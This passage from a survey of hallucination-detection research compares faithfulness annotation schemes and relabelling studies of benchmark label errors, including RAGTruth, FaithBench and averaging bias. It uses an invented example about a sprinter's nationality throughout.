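InFusE, the NLI metric that compares each summary sentence with a growing set of source sentences, did slightly worse than guessing. GPT-5 did much better but still missed about a third of the unfaithful sentences. The retrieved pages came from a collection the annotators had saved, so a detector that had to search the whole web might gain less from retrieval.

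A further test covered all the sentences. It ordered the labels from contradicting, the least faithful, to explicitly supported, and checked whether a detector's verdicts followed that order. For each pair of sentences with different labels, a detector gets an error of 1 if it orders them wrongly and ½ if it gives both the same verdict. GPT-5 with web pages had an average error of 32.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector with only two possible verdicts cannot reach zero, because many pairs will tie. With the shares given above, one that perfectly separated the two supported labels from the rest would still have an error of about 18%.

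The language models also tried to assign the detailed labels. They identified few of the out-dependent sentences and labelled most of them faithful. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* suggests this is likely because the models used their internal knowledge without detecting that they had. A person who already knows about the green jacket could easily make the same mistake, and perhaps a model that already associates the name Marc Dupont with Belgium could too.

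### Separate judgements of source and correctness

An "out-dependent" statement goes beyond the document and is true. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) has annotators judge these two properties separately. Perez gave language models a short "brief" of statistics about a neighbourhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi and asked them questions about it. The models could use general knowledge for anything the brief did not cover, but they were not to contradict the brief.

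Annotators split each answer into atomic claims. They first decide whether a claim could have come from the brief alone, and then whether it is correct. They check claims from the brief against the brief and other claims against real-world facts, but the brief takes precedence if the two conflict.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Could come from the brief alone | Brief-true | Brief-false |
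| Needs outside information | Recall | Hallucination |

In one example, an answer about Paris mentions 8,440 residents, which matches the brief (brief-true), and over 90 restaurants, though the brief lists 79 (brief-false). It also calls the area one of the liveliest corners of the Marais. This is recall, because the description is right but the brief does not name the neighbourhood. The answer's mention of three metro stations is a hallucination, because the brief contains nothing about transport and the number has no support. The two wrong numbers have different causes, since the model misread the brief on restaurants and went beyond it on metro stations.

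In the Dupont summary, this scheme labels the claims that Dupont won and that he is a sprinter as brief-true. It labels the claim that he is Belgian as recall in variant A and as a hallucination in variant B. A user who wants only faithful statements can reject the claim about his nationality in both variants, while one who also welcomes true background can keep it in variant A.

It is still difficult to tell whether a claim comes from the brief or from outside knowledge. One person and a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, each labelled the same 2,203 claims. They agreed on 85.0% of them, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.685. When Perez merged the four labels into "acceptable" and "error", agreement rose to 91.6%, so many of the disagreements were about the source of a claim rather than whether it was acceptable. In 88 of the 330 disagreements, the person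 labelled a general statement as following from the brief and the model labelled it as recall. One example was the statement that convenience stores offer limited fresh produce.

Variant D raises the same problem. If the source says that Dupont runs for the Belgian team, "Belgian" might be a fair reading of the source or a fact from outside it. Variant C can be unclear too, because a model that calls a French sprinter Belgian may have misread the source or relied on its own knowledge. Similarly, the person labelled 44 claims brief-false, while the model labelled them hallucinations. In these claims, an answer accepted a user's false statement that conflicted with the brief.

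### The four variants under each scheme

Schemes that judge only the relation between the two texts must treat variants A and B alike. FaithBench, VeriGray and the scheme for source and correctness separate them, but only if annotators can find out where Dupont comes from. The labels from these schemes can also go out of date, as Juncker's title did.

Nobody has labelled these invented sentences under the schemes, so the verdicts in the table below come from applying the published rules. An asterisk marks verdicts that also require a judgement the rules do not settle. Each verdict covers the whole sentence, except under RAGTruth and the scheme for source and correctness, where it covers only the word or claim "Belgian".

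| Scheme | A: no nationality given, he is Belgian | B: no nationality given, he is not Belgian | C: the source calls him French | D: he runs for the Belgian team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict NLI | Neutral | Neutral | Contradiction, or neutral if he could hold both nationalities* | Neutral, unless an eligibility rule is added* |
| Attributable to Identified Sources | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Depends on whether the annotator accepts the inference* |
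| BEGIN, first version | Hallucination | Hallucination | Contradiction by definition, but probably hallucination by the scoring procedure* | Entailment or hallucination* |
| BEGIN, final version | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Fully attributable or not attributable* |
| RAGTruth | Baseless information, with the mark for possibly true details* | Baseless information | Conflict | Subtle baseless information, or no mark* |
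| FaithBench | Benign, if readers would welcome it* | Unwanted, extrinsic | Unwanted, intrinsic | Consistent or benign* |
| VeriGray | Out-dependent | Fabricated | Contradicting, if "French" rules out "Belgian"* | Out-dependent, if only citizens can join the team* |
| Source and correctness | Recall | Hallucination | Brief-false or hallucination* | Brief-true or recall* |

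## How far faithfulness labels can be trusted

Annotators applying a faithfulness rule can still miss an added detail or disagree about whether the source supports it. Several research groups have looked for these problems by relabelling the same texts, usually using language models to select which labels people should recheck.

### Errors and ambiguity in fact-checking benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including RAGTruth. Each example pairs a document with a statement, and its label records whether the document supports the statement. Seo and colleagues first used a language model to remove statements that could not be checked in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation".

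Four language models then checked every statement and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the examples, at least one model's verdict differed from the human label. Another model checked whether each explanation covered every important part of the statement, gave a verdict that matched its reasoning, and contained only sound steps. This left 344 examples with a convincing case against the human label. Five of the researchers reviewed these, two per example.

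The reviewers judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable. When neither saw anything to debate, they counted the original label as wrong if both accepted the reasoning, and the model as wrong if both rejected it. They called the remaining examples ambiguous.

| Result of the review | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 117 | 6.7% |
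| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 3.9% |

About 16% of the examples had a wrong or debatable label. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full benchmarks, because they filtered the statements, balanced the labels and inspected only a fifth of the examples. The two reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, and they went back over 171 of them to separate slips from real disagreements.

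Many of the ambiguous examples involve the kind of detail a summary might add. In the largest group, at 37.7%, the document gives incomplete or indirect information, as when a statement includes a person's full name and the document does not. Unclear language accounts for 29.6%, outside knowledge for 20.1% and numerical precision for 10.1%. One example depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club.

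Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth as OpenAI's o1 and two other reasoning models moved ahead of it. But the method may favour general-purpose language models, because it used four of them to select which labels to question. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but the remaining general-purpose models may have similar biases.

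The method also misses any mistake that people and models share. If an annotator accepted an unsupported "Belgian" and all four models did too, the example never reached a reviewer. Models do overlook fine details in the statement, and did so in 47% of their confirmed errors.

### Unmarked spans in RAGTruth

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, relabelled RAGTruth's evaluation set of 2,675 responses because they thought the original annotators had missed many unsupported words. An earlier project, RAGTruth++, had relabelled 408 of the responses and raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865.

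A language model flagged 1,546 responses, about 58%, where its output differed from the original labels. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Of the responses whose labels changed, 676 previously had no marked spans. The researchers added 3,540 spans in total.

| Type of error | New spans | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.6% | The easiest place to enter Syria becomes "a common route to Syria" |
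| Inconsistent number or logic | 900 | 25.4% | 95 passengers and 5 crew become "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% | Tentative reasoning about a defamation suit becomes a firm conclusion |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.1% | A plaintiff called "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% | |

The example of unsupported generalisation resembles the Dupont summary. Its main point is that someone bought a visa to Turkey, and the unsupported description, "a common route to Syria", is attached to the country's name. Annotators who judge mainly the at-issue content could easily miss it. But Yu and colleagues sorted the spans by type of error, not by position in the sentence, so the 38.6% is not a rate of accommodation. A nationality guessed from a name might instead belong under prior knowledge.

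The new labels have limits too. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 both as the number of responses the model flagged and as the number whose labels changed. If both figures are right, the reviewers changed the original label of every response the model flagged. The model may have been very accurate, or its flags may have influenced the reviewers.

The researchers left the other 1,129 responses unchanged after checking 70 of them and finding over 98% correct, or at most one error. Even so, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%, or nearly 90 responses. Yu and colleagues also used the new labels to test their own detector, which relies on a language model. It beat the other detectors, but it may have had an advantage because the labels were revised with a language model's help.

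Seo and colleagues reviewed a sample of 100 examples from RAGTruth and found little sign of missed errors. They set 7 aside as ambiguous, and the number labelled as supported was 50 both before and after the review. They judged single statements that had survived strict filtering, whereas Yu and colleagues searched whole responses for any unsupported words. The number of errors found by relabelling evidently depends a great deal on how people look for them.

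### Averaging instead of checking every claim

Under the strict rule, a summary's label is the minimum of its sentence labels, where 1 means faithful and 0 means unfaithful. A summary with the sentence labels 1, 1 and 0 should therefore get 0, although their average is 0.67. *Averaging Bias* argues that human labels are closer to the average, because annotators rely on an overall impression when a text is too long to check piece by piece.

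The benchmarks in the study have only one label per summary, so the researchers had five language models label every sentence. They calculated how well the minimum and the average of these sentence labels correlated with the benchmark's label. They proved that the minimum should correlate better if annotators follow the strict rule and the models make few enough errors. If the average correlates at least as well, the annotators are probably not following the rule.

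The researchers also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models rejected at least one sentence. For each benchmark, a reviewer checked the rejected sentences in up to 25 of these summaries.

| Benchmark | Models for which the average did better | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence all five models rejected | Rejected sentences the reviewer found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
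| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The correlations are weaker evidence about annotators than they appear. In HaluEval, existing news summaries were labelled faithful and ChatGPT was told to write unfaithful versions, so the labels don't come from human judgement. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions, and more than half of the sentences in a hand-checked sample were fragments or otherwise unclear. Excluding those sentences, only 4% of the sampled texts mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, and the minimum and the average can differ only in such texts.

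On AggreFact-CNN, the proof requires the five models to mislabel fewer than 17.5% of sentences. Their estimated error rates were 12% to 16%, but all five confidence intervals extend above 17.5%. Some of the benchmark's labels also come from people who marked individual errors, and a fixed rule then labeled any summary with a marked error unfaithful. These annotators could miss an error, but the rule prevented them from averaging an error they marked against the rest of the summary.

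The manual review is more convincing. Outside HaluEval, the reviewer found 37 of the 51 rejected sentences unfaithful. A few were stray text from web pages, such as an invitation to click for more football news, but others were real mistakes. One summary put Barcelona six points ahead, but according to the source, their manager was six games from winning the title.

### The same pattern inside single sentences

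Another test in *Averaging Bias* is closer to the problem of added details. It used 10,270 summary sentences that people had labelled one at a time. A language model split each sentence into atomic claims, about five on average, and the same five models checked the claims. The average score again correlated better with the human label than the minimum score did, for every model on both datasets. With the largest model, the correlations were 0.47 for the average and 0.34 for the minimum on one dataset, and 0.28 and 0.20 on the other.

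Model errors could produce much of this difference. If a model judges each claim correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it accepts all five claims of a fully supported sentence only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Scoring by the minimum then wrongly fails the other 41% of such sentences, while the average score usually drops only a little.

The researchers therefore looked for sentences that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models rejected a claim. These made up 13.9% of the faithful sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. A reviewer checked ten from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from the first and five from the second. If these small samples are typical, about 5% of the sentences that people labelled faithful contain an error that all five models can detect. Errors that only some of the models detect would raise this figure.

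In one confirmed case, much like the "Belgian" example, a sentence calls a condition a "rare autosomal recessive disorder", and the source supports everything except "rare". In another case, the source reports that "the ayes have it", but the summary says a resolution passed with unanimous support. A text with a small unsupported addition can therefore be labelled faithful, just as it can be labelled entailed.

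The study does not show that the cause is the same. Its explanation is the mental effort of checking a long text against a long source. NLI premises and hypotheses are usually short, yet 97 of 100 annotators accepted "said the report", so effort alone cannot explain accommodation. Some errors in the study are also not additions. An annotator who accepts "Resolution 20-0386" when the source has "21-0386" probably failed to compare the two numbers, rather than deciding that a small extra detail does not matter.

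The two explanations also predict different results. If annotators average, an unsupported claim should be easier to miss when more supported sentences surround it, even if it has its own sentence. If they accommodate, "Marc Dupont is Belgian" should be easy to catch as a separate sentence and harder as a modifier, whatever the length of the summary. An experiment could vary the summary's length and the claim's position separately, but *Averaging Bias* varied neither.

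### Two criteria for the same answers

Sometimes a label looks wrong because it measures something other than what the test is meant to measure. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which a model answers a general-knowledge question and an automatic method compares the answer with a short reference. Some methods flag anything the reference does not support, although the test is meant to find false answers.

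Valjakka and colleagues write both criteria as formulas. Here *a* is the answer, *R* is the reference and *c* is a claim in the answer. A value of 1 means the answer counts as hallucinated.

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is specific, checkable and false, and 0 otherwise

The first formula flags any claim that the reference does not support. The second flags claims that contradict the reference and specific details that are false. If the reference answer is "Paris", both formulas flag "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is unsupported and false. Only the first flags an added detail that is true but unsupported. The formulas therefore disagree about variant A of the Dupont example, where Dupont is Belgian, and agree about variant B, where he is not.

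To measure the disagreement, Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 900 answers under both criteria. They wrote a short prompt and a more detailed one for each, to separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of the wording.

| What changed between prompts | What stayed the same | Answers whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | Short format | 29.6% |
| The criterion | Detailed format | 34.2% |
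| The format | Factual correctness | 4.3% |
| The format | Faithfulness | 9.9% |

With the short prompts, about 266 labels changed, and the published error counts imply that the faithfulness prompt was stricter in all but about three of them. Labels would probably change less often for summaries, because the references here are only a few words long and leave almost any added detail unsupported. Taken literally, the first formula even rejects "Paris, the capital of France", although the extra words only repeat the question.

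People labelled the 900 answers only for factual correctness. The study can therefore show that a faithfulness criterion is a poor test of truth, but not how accurately the models applied that criterion. An NLI model that compared the answers with the references disagreed with the human labels 474 times, and in 468 of those cases it flagged an answer that people had labelled correct. Many of those 468 verdicts may be correct as judgements of faithfulness.

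Models also applied the same faithfulness prompt very differently. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 answers that people considered factually correct, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84. Under the detailed factual-correctness prompt, the numbers were 76 and 54. Valjakka and colleagues did not identify the reason. Claude may have accepted true additions despite an instruction not to use external knowledge, as some people do when they know or assume that an added detail is true.

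### Error or legitimate disagreement

When two annotators give different labels, neither has necessarily made a mistake. Readers know different things, so a sentence that one reader can infer from the source may be new information to another. On this view, a benchmark that allows only one label for the Red Devils example hides a real difference between readers. Seo and colleagues partly accept this, since they set their ambiguous examples aside instead of correcting them.

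*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* instead attributes many of these disputes to guidelines that don't specify what knowledge annotators may use, and reviews several FaithBench labels as examples. One document mentions "the 46th Booker Prize" without giving the year, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. Every FaithBench annotator accepted the summary. Under VeriGray's rules, the sentence depends on outside knowledge, because a reader has to find out the year elsewhere.

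The right rule for added details depends on what the text is for. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer should come only from the company's documents, because such details differ between plans and change over time. A newspaper might let its summaries add a politician's title if an editor can confirm it. Annotators can apply either rule if the guidelines state it in advance, and users of the labels can then tell what "faithful" means.

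Guidance may change these judgements. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, o1 accepted 53% of the statements whose ambiguity came from outside knowledge, down from 84%. This group contained only 32 statements, and lower acceptance does not by itself mean better judgement. People may also respond to guidance differently from a model.

A rule about outside knowledge cannot settle every dispute, because outside knowledge was the main cause of only a fifth of the ambiguous examples in Seo's study. Another FaithBench document reports Turkey's claim that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary has "Syrian airspace". All the annotators rejected the summary, but *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* treats it as ambiguous because "its" could refer to more than one country. The guidelines would also need a policy for unclear wording, such as recording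 both readings.

Guidelines also cannot stop annotators from overlooking things. Accepting Resolution 20-0386 for Resolution 21-0386 is an error, because no difference in background knowledge makes them the same. Accepting "Belgian" in variants A and B is also an error if the guidelines forbid external knowledge. In variant D, where he runs for the Belgian team, two careful annotators could still disagree unless the guidelines specify whether they may assume that national teams admit only citizens.
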